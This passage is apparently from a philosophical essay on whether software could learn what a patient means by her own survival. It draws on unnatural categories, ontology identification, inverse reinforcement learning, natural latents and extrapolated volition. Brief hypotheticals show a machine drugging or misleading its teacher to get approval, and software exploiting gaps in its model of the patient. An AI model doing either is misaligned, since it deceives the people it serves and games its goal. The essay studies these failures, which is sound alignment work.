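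"Coherent" here describes a model's account of itself, whereas the consistency conditions apply to its preferences. A model could give a muddled account its highest rating and still choose consistently, or endorse a clear account and choose as though another were true. The ratings are also answers to questions, from systems trained on much human writing about selves. Better evidence of what models treat as themselves would come from an experiment that gave them Dai's choice, with real consequences for another instance. The experiment would need to repeat the choice under each description, to see whether a model told that it is its weights gives the 2 and a model told that it is a single conversation takes the 1.

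If the model's choices did follow the descriptions, whoever wrote the prompt would decide what its preferences about itself referred to. But the patient had a sense of herself long before anyone gave her a theory of it, so a new description from her software can't settle what she meant.

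## Can a system learn such a category from examples or from modelling people?

The patient's software has years of her words and choices on file, and it could try to learn from them what she meant by "me", so that nobody would have to define survival. If she had labelled some examples before she fell ill, the software could look for the rule behind her labels or build a model of her.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on unnatural categories describes how learning from examples can fail even for a category as ordinary as "paperclip". A teacher who wants a machine to make paperclips shows it many paperclips and many other objects, including near misses such as staples and glue sticks. The machine forms an internal concept and sorts new objects just as the teacher does, so he makes that concept its goal. Later, when the machine is far more powerful, its options include something that was never in its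 training set, a paperclip shape the size of a molecule. If asked, the teacher would have agonised for a while and decided that these shapes weren't real paperclips, but nobody asks him, and the machine fills the universe with them.

The machine's concept fitted every example it had been given, but the machine ended up making disputed cases because those scored highest. A gram of iron makes about one ordinary paperclip, but its roughly 10²² atoms are enough for a billion billion clips of ten thousand atoms each. A machine that counts these tiny clips as paperclips will make hardly any others.

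Categories that people use for prediction don't face this pressure. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people form such categories to fit the things around them. Two office workers may draw the boundary of "paperclip" differently and never find out, because everything in their drawers falls well inside both boundaries or well outside both. If something new turns up, they can make a new category for it. But someone who hands over a goal has to convey the whole concept, including its borderline cases, because whoever pursues the goal may change what there is to classify.

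The scan poses the same problem for the patient's software. The copy could run for two centuries, so even a 2 per cent chance that it was her would make the software rate the scan above two years of ordinary care.

The machine could ask its teacher what counts, but Yudkowsky only hinted in reply that the trouble lies in the words "ask", "me" and "say yes". A machine could get a yes by asking a misleading question or drugging the teacher. It also has to know who the teacher is. Another commenter imagined a machine that identifies its teacher from his DNA, rough brain scans and a log of his life. It then meets an alien intelligence simulating vast numbers of beings who fit this description but want only to sort pebbles into correct heaps, so it helps them sort. Something similar could happen to the patient. Her software can't ask her about the scan while she is unconscious, but it could scan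 her anyway and ask the copy, who would say she had survived.

### One missing example

Suppose the software considers three rules for whether someone is the same person as before. The first requires the same living brain, the second the same memories, and the third at least one of the two.

| Case | Same brain | Same memories | The patient's label | Brain rule | Memory rule | Either-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
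| She wakes after a night's sleep | Yes | Yes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| A stranger wakes in the next bed | No | No | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| A woman wakes with permanent amnesia | Yes | No | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| The copy wakes | No | Yes | None | Different | Same | Same |

The software begins with a probability of one third for each rule. All three rules predict the labels for sleepers and strangers with certainty, so after ten thousand such labels each probability is still one third. The label for amnesia eliminates the memory rule and leaves the other two at one half each. Those two rules disagree about the copy. Only a case with the same memories and a different brain could distinguish them, and none has occurred.

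A preference for simple rules doesn't reliably break the tie. "Same brain" is the shorter rule in the table's vocabulary, but the either-one rule would be just as short for a learner that already had a word for "continuous in at least one way". The patient could have labelled an imaginary scan in advance, but Williams's two descriptions of the same machine suggest that her label would have depended on the wording of the question.

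### From easy questions to hard ones

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) examines what would follow if someone found a method of learning concepts that people could trust beyond its examples. It responds to a report on how to get honest answers out of an AI model that predicts well but works in an unfamiliar way. In this setting a *predictor* is a trained model that forecasts sensor readings, such as later video from a vault with a diamond in it. A *reporter* reads the predictor's intermediate calculations and answers one question, for example whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can label an *easy set* of cases without error. From these labels, the method has to find a reporter that meets two conditions:

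- *Safety*: the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- *Generalisation*: the reporter answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

Each condition looks modest, but together they seem to let a system extend its first labels to every case. Safety means that any new yes is correct, so someone can add it to the training set, train a new predictor and find a new reporter, which will give another new yes. If a suitable predictor exists as long as any cases remain, the process stops only once it answers every case correctly. Software that began with labels for sleep and routine operations might then answer correctly about scans and fission without anyone labelling those cases.

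The essay treats this as a reason to think that no such method exists, because extending a concept to strange cases requires knowing what the concept is for. Its example is a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended their categories in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. But the labels in the easy set cover only matters of fact, so it is hard to see how a method could infer the organisers' goals from those labels alone, as it would need to do to extend "licensed pilot" correctly.

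A method could avoid this by stopping before it reached such cases, but it would have to know when to stop. In the discussion of the essay, one of its writers imagined a surgical robot that could turn a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to ask about this. Mirroring the diamond in the vault would do no harm, nor would moving or rotating the diamond or the dog. A system has to know what people value about dogs to recognise that, of these operations, only mirroring the dog is dangerous.

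The essay offers no formal proof, and commenters found several gaps in its argument. Another of the essay's examples is a program that decides whether a Hungarian text is about astrology. A commenter proposed a reporter whose only new ability is to delete a blank space from the end of a text and classify what is left, so in each round it handles texts with one more blank space than before. This reporter meets both conditions and improves forever, but it never learns anything more about astrology. Handling one new case per round is therefore not enough to reach every case.

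Others objected that no reporter can be perfectly safe, since repetition can't extract more information than the original labels contain. If each round adds one label with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that a thousand rounds contain no error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A defender of the essay suggested training separate reporters on video, laser and sound recordings and accepting only answers they all agree on. But reporters with the same gap in their training may well agree on the same wrong answer.

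The most important objection for the patient is that the true category need not cover every case. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some hard ones, and return "ambiguous" for the rest, such as a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled. A planner that acts only on a clear yes might never need those answers. This seems right, and it means a trustworthy reporter wouldn't have to settle every question about personal survival. It doesn't fully answer the example of the dog, because the reporter still has to classify a mirrored dog as ambiguous but not a rotated one. Like the scan, the patient's anaesthetics interrupted her stream of experience, and ordinary metabolism replaces her atoms. Her software would have to detect that the scan differs from these in a way she would want it to flag.

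### What behaviour leaves open

The software could also study what the patient did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what people want from how they behave, usually by assuming that they act to get what they want, apart from random mistakes. But people's mistakes are often systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

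Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* R gives a score to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if

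p(R) = π

Any reward function at all can fit, because one possible planner ignores R and produces π regardless. Suppose the patient took her pills every morning. Here are four pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly competent, with human biases | High scores for staying alive | She wanted to live and mostly acted accordingly |
| Does whatever scores highest at that moment | One point for whatever she in fact did | She wanted to take pills, and everything else she did she also wanted |
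| Ignores the reward function | Zero everywhere | She wanted nothing |
| The competent planner, reversed | High scores for dying | She wanted to die and was consistently bad at it |

More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. They show that preferring the simplest pair, meaning the one produced by the shortest program, doesn't help either. Any pair that fits can be used to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The pairs in the second and third rows are close to the minimum because they consist of that description and a few extra instructions. The competent pair also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Reversing that pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can barely distinguish a wish to live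 from a wish to die.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express these operations briefly. The claim that the sensible pair is much longer than the others rests on informal arguments, because a definition of "sensible" would already solve most of the problem. Even so, the result is hard to avoid, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's irrationality.

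Most people would accept the assumption that someone who takes her pills probably wants to live. This assumption rules out the last three rows of the table. It doesn't settle whether she would accept the scan, because she would take the same pills whether she wanted her brain or her memories to survive.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argued that the difficulty would remain even if people were perfectly rational. A *latent variable* is something in a model that the agent infers but doesn't observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. People's values are mostly about latent variables. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, and they care about strangers whom their choices will never affect. Their behaviour can't reveal a preference about those strangers. Behaviour also depends only on a person's estimates of latent variables, so it can't show what she would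 want if those estimates were wrong.

Wentworth imagined an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in a news photograph, but they don't notice massacres that never reached the news, so the AI infers that people prefer massacres to go unreported. To do better, it has to work out what, if anything, the variables in people's mental models correspond to in the world. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that used her model of the world would make bad predictions, and one that used a better model might have no variable for ghosts. The patient's "my consciousness" could turn out to be like "ghost", or like "tree", which corresponds to a pattern that even an alien with a very different model could find.

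A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that no general procedure should settle from outside how to match a person's concepts to a new model, because she may have preferences about that too. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* treats the limited evidence as a problem of generalisation, in which a system has to predict most of what people care about from a small sample. It argues that human values have a generative structure. If that is true of the patient, her views on divorce, amnesia and her mother's dementia might be evidence of how she would view the scan, although none of them is about copying.

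### Concepts that other minds would share

The hope that survival is more like "tree" than "ghost" is an instance of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. This hypothesis, proposed by Wentworth, says that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. *Abstractions are not Natural* states a version of it in order to argue against it. If the hypothesis held for the concepts people care about, a learner would have a short list of candidates before it saw any labels, and a few labels would be enough to choose among them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that infants seem to learn words this way. Infants pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they heard it.

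Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems make part of this precise. Take two things that an agent can observe, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ in its model. Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once the agent knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

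In an earlier illustration by Wentworth and Lorell, Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy with the purple lines erased, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished pictures because anyone can read them off either picture, and someone who knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture by looking at Alice's. The temperature of a gas is similar. Measuring any small region gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of particles in one region doesn't help predict the motion of particles in a distant one.

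Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables, and each agent's variables fully explain the connection between the two observations. The theorem guarantees that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of the other agent's variables. This is because the second agent's variables capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and that includes the natural latent, since it can be read from either observation alone.

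The guarantee also fails for any variable that isn't natural. The second agent might use the whole of X₁ as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains everything it has in common with X₂, or it might equally use X₂. A variable that is a function of the agent's latent variable in both cases must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, which the theorem allows. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with the same coin. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer as the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair toss. Almost all of it comes from coins that are close to fair, for which the uncertainty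 is roughly one bit. A concept can therefore meet the conditions very well on average and still give almost no guidance in borderline cases. If "same person" is such a concept, two learners could agree about billions of ordinary mornings but disagree about the scan, with hardly any effect on the average error.

### Persons and consciousness as natural latents

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, coins and dogs as examples and rarely covers anything as fuzzy as friendship. It lists concepts that someone should work through carefully, including consciousness and a particular dog called Fido. What follows is a rough attempt at the patient's versions of both.

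Wentworth and Lorell mention processes in which part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The stable part is then an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. A complete record of the patient in January and another from December would both contain her genes, her scars, her language and most of her memories. Her mood and her position in bed have changed many times in between, and her mood in January doesn't help predict her mood in December. The stable part of her comes close to meeting both conditions, so any observer who could explain what the two records have in common would have the information to pick her out. This is a success for the hopeful view, because the observer wouldn't have to know what she values.

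But the mediation condition requires the latent variable to include everything the two records share. If it left out the scar on her knee, the scar in January would still help to predict the scar in December. The natural latent therefore contains the scar along with her memories, whether or not the scar matters to her. Longer periods cause another problem because she gradually loses memories. Including all her memories violates redundancy, because the lost ones can't be recovered from a later record, and leaving them all out violates mediation, because the surviving ones still connect the two records. Over a lifetime there may be no natural latent that resembles a whole person.

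If a person can be copied, the natural latent depends on which records someone compares. A record of the patient before the scan and a record of the copy afterwards share her memories and character, so the natural latent consists mainly of those. Records of a woman before and after total amnesia share a living brain and body, so the natural latent consists mainly of those instead. The theory gives no reason to call one of these latents "the person" rather than the other.

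If the clinic makes two copies, they are like Alice's and Bob's pictures. The memories from before the scan are the green lines, and each copy adds purple lines of her own. Observers could recover the shared past from either copy, and they would agree about what it contained. But the green lines don't settle which picture is the original sheet of paper, or whether that matters.

For consciousness, let X₁ be what someone says and does during a minute and X₂ a recording of her brain activity in that minute. Either is usually enough to show whether she is awake or under deep anaesthesia, although X₁ would not be enough if she were awake but paralysed. Being awake doesn't satisfy mediation by itself, because what she is looking at also affects both her words and her brain activity. A variable that met both conditions would have to include much of what she was perceiving and thinking.

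If Frankish is right that consciousness consists of functional states, a variable like this might come close to what people mean by the word. A copy that worked properly would have it too. If consciousness is a private quality beyond those states, neither recording determines it, and redundancy fails. Another observer could then predict both recordings perfectly with a model that had no variable for the quality. So natural latents can't settle the dispute about zombies, and a learner that relied on them would in effect assume the functional view.

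### Doubts about natural abstractions

Some critics doubt that the theory reaches even simpler concepts. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* pointed out that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so they form a different kind of group from dogs or gases. Another suggested that the meanings of words such as "honesty" and "pest" include a judgement of good or bad. An ambush in wartime deceives the enemy, but people hesitate to call it dishonest because they don't always think it wrong. This suggestion is very close to Yudkowsky's account of unnatural categories. If the meaning of "survival" also includes such a judgement, a mind without human values would not draw the same boundary around it as humans do, however well it could predict.

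Reviewers of an earlier version of the theory objected that its results depend on how the world is divided into variables. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, into small regions of space that directly affect only their neighbours. A reviewer answered that it is also reasonable to describe a cloud of particles, as physicists do, by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, even though this mixes information from every region. The 2025 theorems assume that the two agents can agree on a division. This is a mild assumption for a gas, but much of the disagreement about the patient is over whether to compare her with the copy or with her own body.

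The reviewers also complained that the early theorems applied to infinite systems and that few experiments had tested the hypothesis. The 2025 theorems cover finitely many observations and allow for error, which addresses much of the first complaint. The second is harder to address because people disagree about what would count as a test. Some defenders treat the hypothesis as a claim about environments, which finding a mind with unusual concepts wouldn't refute. One critic reasonably asked them what evidence would refute it.

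### What researchers find inside language models

Wentworth and Lorell find the evidence from trained neural networks somewhat encouraging. Researchers have found many structures in these networks that seem to represent human concepts. They can also often merge separately trained networks into one that works, which would be surprising if each network represented the world in its own way. These findings support the view that models and people share many concepts, at least for familiar material.

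*Asking without Telling* (2020) found something close to the category of a person in BERT and ELMo, two early language models. The study trained a simple classifier to answer yes-or-no questions from the models' internal representations, but forced it to sort each input into unlabelled groups as an intermediate step. Some of the groups separated the names of people from other names. Others followed distinctions that the standard human labels didn't mark, such as between large and small numbers. So a model can acquire a category like personhood from text alone. But separating "Napoleon" from "Paris" doesn't require a criterion for whether a later person would be the same Napoleon.

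Finding a concept in a model also doesn't provide a reliable way to control it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a model's internal activity into separate features. A feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Changing one feature often altered several concepts, even in idealised conditions. A developer who made a feature for "the patient is alive" the software's goal might therefore be promoting other things as well.

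*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages are inadequate for describing what models represent, and proposes new words. If that is right, a model that uses "survive" exactly as people do in conversation might still rely on internal distinctions that people have no words for. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint, asks what could show that a system understands the language it uses, and notes that people have asked the same about animals and infants.

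Ordinary conversation would be a poor test of whether a model shares the patient's concept of survival, because it involves cases like sleepers and strangers, for which every rule in the earlier table gives the same answer. A useful test would ask both the model and the patient about scans, fissions and gradual replacement, in several wordings, and check whether their answers changed together. It would have to use her own answers rather than an average, because people disagree too much about such cases to share a single verdict.

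The model might also reason its way to an answer instead of recalling one. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks for the kind of argument used in philosophy and in forecasting the future of AI, where practical experiments can't show who is right. A high score would be some reason to take a model's arguments about the scan seriously, but it wouldn't show that the patient would accept the conclusion, since philosophers who reason very well still disagree about teletransportation.

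### Knowing the word and pursuing the thing

The paperclip learner's problem was that its concept differed from its teacher's, but even a system with the right concept would need a goal that refers to it. Software could predict the patient's use of "me" perfectly and attach no importance to whether she lives, just as a swindler may know exactly what his victim means by "safe investment" without wanting to provide one.

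The goal could also refer to the wrong part of the system's knowledge. Suppose developers give a high score to any outcome that the software's model of the patient would describe as "I survived". The software might then look for outcomes that the modelled patient would wrongly describe that way. For example, it might prefer a cheap copy with false memories to an expensive one with true memories, because the modelled patient couldn't tell them apart. The patient's wish was about what happens to her, and her descriptions are only evidence of that. To pursue the wish, the software would have to discount them where it had information that she lacked.

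This works as long as her descriptions are evidence of something. For an ordinary operation they are, and the software could correct a mistaken report by examining her. But if she never formed a view that covers the scan, even a perfect model of her could only predict her answer to a particular wording of the question. The model might predict that she would accept the scan under one description and refuse it under another. Both predictions could be correct, and the software would still have to choose which wording to use, or how long to let her think before taking her answer.

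## What would extrapolated volition do with such a preference?

The software could try to work out what the patient would say after hearing every wording of the question and thinking for as long as she liked, instead of predicting her answer to one wording. Her *extrapolated volition* is what she would want if she knew more, thought longer and were more the person she wished to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the combined extrapolated volition of all humanity.

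In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred, who has never heard of AI, has to say how to program one. Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions that he can't yet put into words. Different possible futures would lead him to write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the future Freds who wrote them. The patient's question about the scan may turn out to be more like the question about the program than the one about the boxes, even though it looks at first as if some fact about copying might settle it.

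### What extrapolation adds to a person

Yudkowsky lists several changes to make to a model of a person. She learns the facts she was missing and gets more time and intelligence to think with. She also grows up further among other people, because people don't form their values alone.

Extrapolation also makes her more like the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he simply hates Steve, but he hopes one day to hate nobody, and without the hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The patient might wish she were less afraid of death, and then she could have less reason to want to continue. Or she might be proud of how hard she clings to life. The procedure has to determine which of her desires she wants included before it works out what they jointly recommend.

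Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which the result can be a poor guide, though he calls them ad hoc:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If the model shows the patient accepting the scan in half of her possible futures and refusing it in the rest, her volition has a large spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. The patient's volition would be muddled if she would resent a refusal because she had wanted to live, and resent an acceptance because she had wanted to live as herself.
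- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, and at a long one she would find the result incomprehensible.

When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way instead of guessing.

"Coherent" in his title means strong agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people, without strong disagreement from others, rather than meeting consistency conditions. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. People could agree about wanting to stay alive even if each of them had circular preferences about pizza. The odd rule about even-numbered dates satisfies every consistency condition but would probably win no support.

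### Why it seems to suit undefined categories

Extrapolation needs much less than De Blanc's method, which needed a model in which someone had already marked the valuable states, or learning from examples, which needed labels that covered the right cases. The patient doesn't have to define survival, as long as she could define it with enough help. Yudkowsky points out that Fred, who doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, would still not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips.

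Extrapolated volition also fits Yudkowsky's later account of unnatural categories. If people draw the boundaries of such categories through moral argument, an AI could predict where the argument would end. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that a person can accept the procedure without knowing the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree on an experiment to measure it. The patient and her daughter could disagree about the scan but both want the software to act on what the patient would think after careful reflection.

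The procedure can also take account of objections to itself. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that people would not want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul. If the procedure found that this was their extrapolated wish, it would stop. The patient believed in a soul, so she might have raised this objection when she gave her instruction, though she might have dropped it after learning more.

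On this approach, the patient's category is determinate if every acceptable way of educating her would lead her to the same verdict about every case. This replaces a question about her concept, which had no answer for the scan, with a question about how her mind would develop. The change is an advance if the different ways of educating her do lead to the same verdicts.

### Three possible results

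Suppose the software models how the patient would think if she learned all of neuroscience, concluded that she has no soul, and then worked through Parfit's arguments about copying and division. At least three things could happen to her old wish.

A person's preference that her consciousness persist might turn into a more precise wish, such as that somebody should go on having her memories and character. Arbital suggests finding the least disruptive replacement by imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. This test works well for warmth but less well for survival. Two women could know exactly what the machine does and still see it differently. One who grew up in a town where everyone has the scan at seventy would probably think of it as a kind of surgery, while one whose town had banned it after a scandal might think of it as a kind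 of suicide.

The wish might also disappear. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that learning where our values came from should undermine them. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it. Some philosophers have argued that evolution similarly undermines egoistic values but not impartial ones. The patient could answer that her wish to go on living isn't a belief and doesn't need evidence. Whether that answer would satisfy her matters more here than whether it is a good one. Dale and Saad note that an AI might change its values in response to such an argument even if the argument was unsound, and the same could happen to the software's model of her.

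If the model of the patient stopped caring whether it continued, the software would have to decide whether the patient herself had stopped caring too. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering. He allows a well-built AI more freedom. By the everyday standard, the patient's instruction would stand, because when she gave it, she would hardly have agreed that she had no real wish to live.

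The third possibility is that the result depends on how the model got there.

### The same lessons in a different order

We could educate the patient in two ways. In one, she reads Parfit first, while everyone she knows has one body and one brain. Like Parfit, she comes to find her death less terrible and to care less about having a long future. Later she lives among uploads for ten years. She likes them and has no doubt that they are conscious, but feels no need to join them.

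In the other, she lives among the uploads first. Her friends go into the clinic on Monday and come to dinner on Friday, and after a few years she says "she survived" of a scanned friend without thinking about it. She makes plans that will take a century. When she later reads Parfit, she finds his arguments a good explanation of why the scan is as safe as it has always seemed to her.

By the end, the two versions have had the same experiences and read the same books. Both accept that identity doesn't matter, but the first concludes that death is less bad, and the second concludes that copying is as good as survival. Parfit drew both conclusions. How much weight she gives each conclusion depends on what she cared about when she encountered it. More information won't remove the difference, because neither version lacks any.

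The values below are the ones used earlier for her vague boundary, but here they belong to two well-informed versions of her.

| Outcome | Parfit first | Uploads first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 |
| Two more years of ordinary life | 2 | 2 |
| The scan | 1 | 200 |

If the software gives probability p to the version who met the uploads first, the average value of the scan is 200p + (1 − p), or 1 + 199p. This exceeds 2 whenever p is above 1/199, about half of one per cent, so the version with the larger numbers nearly always determines the result.

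The software could instead treat the two versions equally by giving each version's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. On average, the scan is then worth 0.5 + 0.5p and two years of life are worth 1 − 0.99p, so the scan scores higher only if p is above about 34 per cent. Nothing the patient said or did supports one scale over the other.

Arbital considers a milder case, a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could predict what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. If her answer varied wildly with how someone explained the circularity, the helper could just let her choose her own toppings and make sure the pizza wasn't poisoned. Yudkowsky recognized that the order of steps in an extrapolation might also matter. If the first order produced no agreement among people, he would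 let the designers try one other but not search through every order, and he didn't want them to pick a result that suited them.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had already met this difficulty in theories of what is good for a person. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 trace these theories to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and compare them with Yudkowsky's proposal. A simple version holds that something is good for you if you would desire it with full information. But someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, and her fully informed self would not want to, because she would already know. Later versions therefore ask what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. Peter Railton's, from 1986, identifies a person's good with what he would "want himself to want" if he contemplated his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no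 errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati called these *ideal advisor* theories.

David Sobel raised four objections to them in 1994, and all four apply to the patient. The first is that a person has too many advisers, because her outlook changes over her life. The informed version of her at forty may disagree with the informed version at seventy. Choosing one is arbitrary, and combining them requires a common scale, as the two calculations above show.

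Sobel's second and third objections start from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can bias a person's judgement of another. The adviser might therefore live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. In the patient's case, her adviser would also have to live as the copy to judge the scan. If the copy is someone else, the adviser would learn only what another person's life is like.

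The fourth objection is that an adviser used to an almost perfect existence might see an ordinary life as people see life after severe brain damage, and decide that the person would be better off dead. One commenter answered that the adviser should also have an accurate model of how the real person would experience each outcome, and should judge the outcomes themselves, not how far they fall below its own condition. This seems right, and it would keep an adviser that had lived for centuries from dismissing the patient's two years. Another commenter thought the adviser would recommend raising the person to its own level, but for the patient that could easily mean the scan or something more drastic.

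Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a parliament to deal with the first three objections. A computer simulates many versions of the person, starting from different moments of her life and developing in different ways. Some of them become delegates, who vote and trade votes. No delegate has to live every life, so none needs to forget anything. The proposal gives a definite result, but somebody still has to appoint the delegates. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing at random would fill most of the parliament with mad delegates. Similarly, the scan would probably win if 70 of the patient's 100 delegates had met the uploads first, and lose if only 30 had. A commenter also asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people think that it finally settles conflicts between people.

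Their main defence is that ideal-adviser theories are accounts of what a person's good is, whereas extrapolation only has to help an AI find out approximately what it is, and an approximation can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This is a fair point about most of what the patient wants, and a parliament of her possible selves would probably know her tastes better than she does. The defence is less helpful for the scan, because the parliament's verdict can't approximate the answer for her unless there already is one.

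The simulations cause a further problem, because a model of a person could be detailed enough to be a person. Yudkowsky considers this possibility and worries that a rule against conscious simulations might bias the extrapolation, or even prevent it from answering questions such as what counts as a conscious simulation. If a copy of the patient would be her, then a sufficiently detailed delegate would be her too, and shutting down the parliament would kill her a hundred times. The software would therefore have to know whether a copy would be her before it could safely run the simulations meant to answer that question.

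### Who is extrapolated?

The parliament leaves open which minds can be delegates. With enough changes, a system can turn a model of the patient into almost any mind, and most of those minds have no claim to speak for her. The natural requirement, that the improved mind still be the patient, is circular because the software started the extrapolation to find out what counts as still being the patient.

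To see the circularity, suppose there are only two candidates. Mind A develops in her own living brain over three hundred years and forgets nearly everything about her present life. Mind B runs on a computer and keeps all of her memories. Only A is eligible if staying the same person requires the same brain, and only B is eligible if it requires the same memories. Now suppose A, after long reflection, says the brain is what counts, while B says memories are. Each rule then selects the mind that approves of it, so the software has two stable answers and no basis for choosing between them.

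If the verdicts were reversed, no answer would be stable. The brain rule would select A, who favours memories. The memory rule would then select B, who favours the brain, and the software would alternate between the two rules forever.

Yudkowsky recognized that a person can't define wisdom as whatever she would call wisdom if she were wiser, because that is circular. She can ask how she would define it if she knew more, then ask the resulting self for a better definition, and repeat until the definitions stop changing. The extrapolation has to start from the person as she is. He also allowed that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable ones, and he accepted that as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. This is reasonable if all the stable answers are pleasant societies, but the patient's two stable answers disagree about whether she wakes up.

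She could try to break the circle by choosing the first step herself. But she may have no opinion about which changes she would survive, or she may have one that she would give up after learning more. The software could instead use a rule that doesn't depend on her opinions, such as "give her all the relevant facts". But a mind that could hold all the facts would be enormously larger than hers, and there are many ways to build one. Arbital concedes that even apparently neutral phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to depend on values themselves, and gives this as one reason why nobody should try the procedure with their first powerful AI.

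### An adviser who is someone else

The best reply is that the adviser doesn't have to be the patient. People follow the advice of doctors and lawyers, who are other people. The improved mind might have authority because of how it developed out of her, or because she would have approved of the process. If so, the software can choose an adviser without a theory of personal identity, which removes the circularity.

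It is clearly not enough for the adviser's mind to be caused by the patient's present mind, since a cult leader who broke her down would also produce a mind with that origin. The software would need a criterion for which causes are suitable. Parfit faced a similar question when he had to decide whether psychological continuity needs its normal cause, but this one is easier because the patient may have firm views about lies, drugs and pressure even if she has none about copying. Those views would exclude many bad advisers.

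Requiring her approval of each step would exclude more. The software could make one small change at a time and continue only if the current version of her trusted the next one. Suppose each version rates the scan from 0 to 100 and trusts any successor whose rating is within 5 points of its own. Starting from 40, ten trusted steps can lead to 90, and eight can lead to 0. Work such as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's, on when agents keep their properties over time, might show that a particular chain was stable, but there could be stable chains to both ends of the scale. The original patient could also insist on approving the final adviser directly. That would protect her from absurd results, but it would also prevent her from learning anything she wasn't already prepared to believe.

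The advice must also be about the patient. If the adviser reports only that it wants its own consciousness to persist, the software learns nothing about the patient from it. Railton's wording avoids this mistake because the adviser says what it would want the actual person to want. The adviser would then consider the patient and choose a criterion of survival on her behalf, as an executor might interpret an unclear will.

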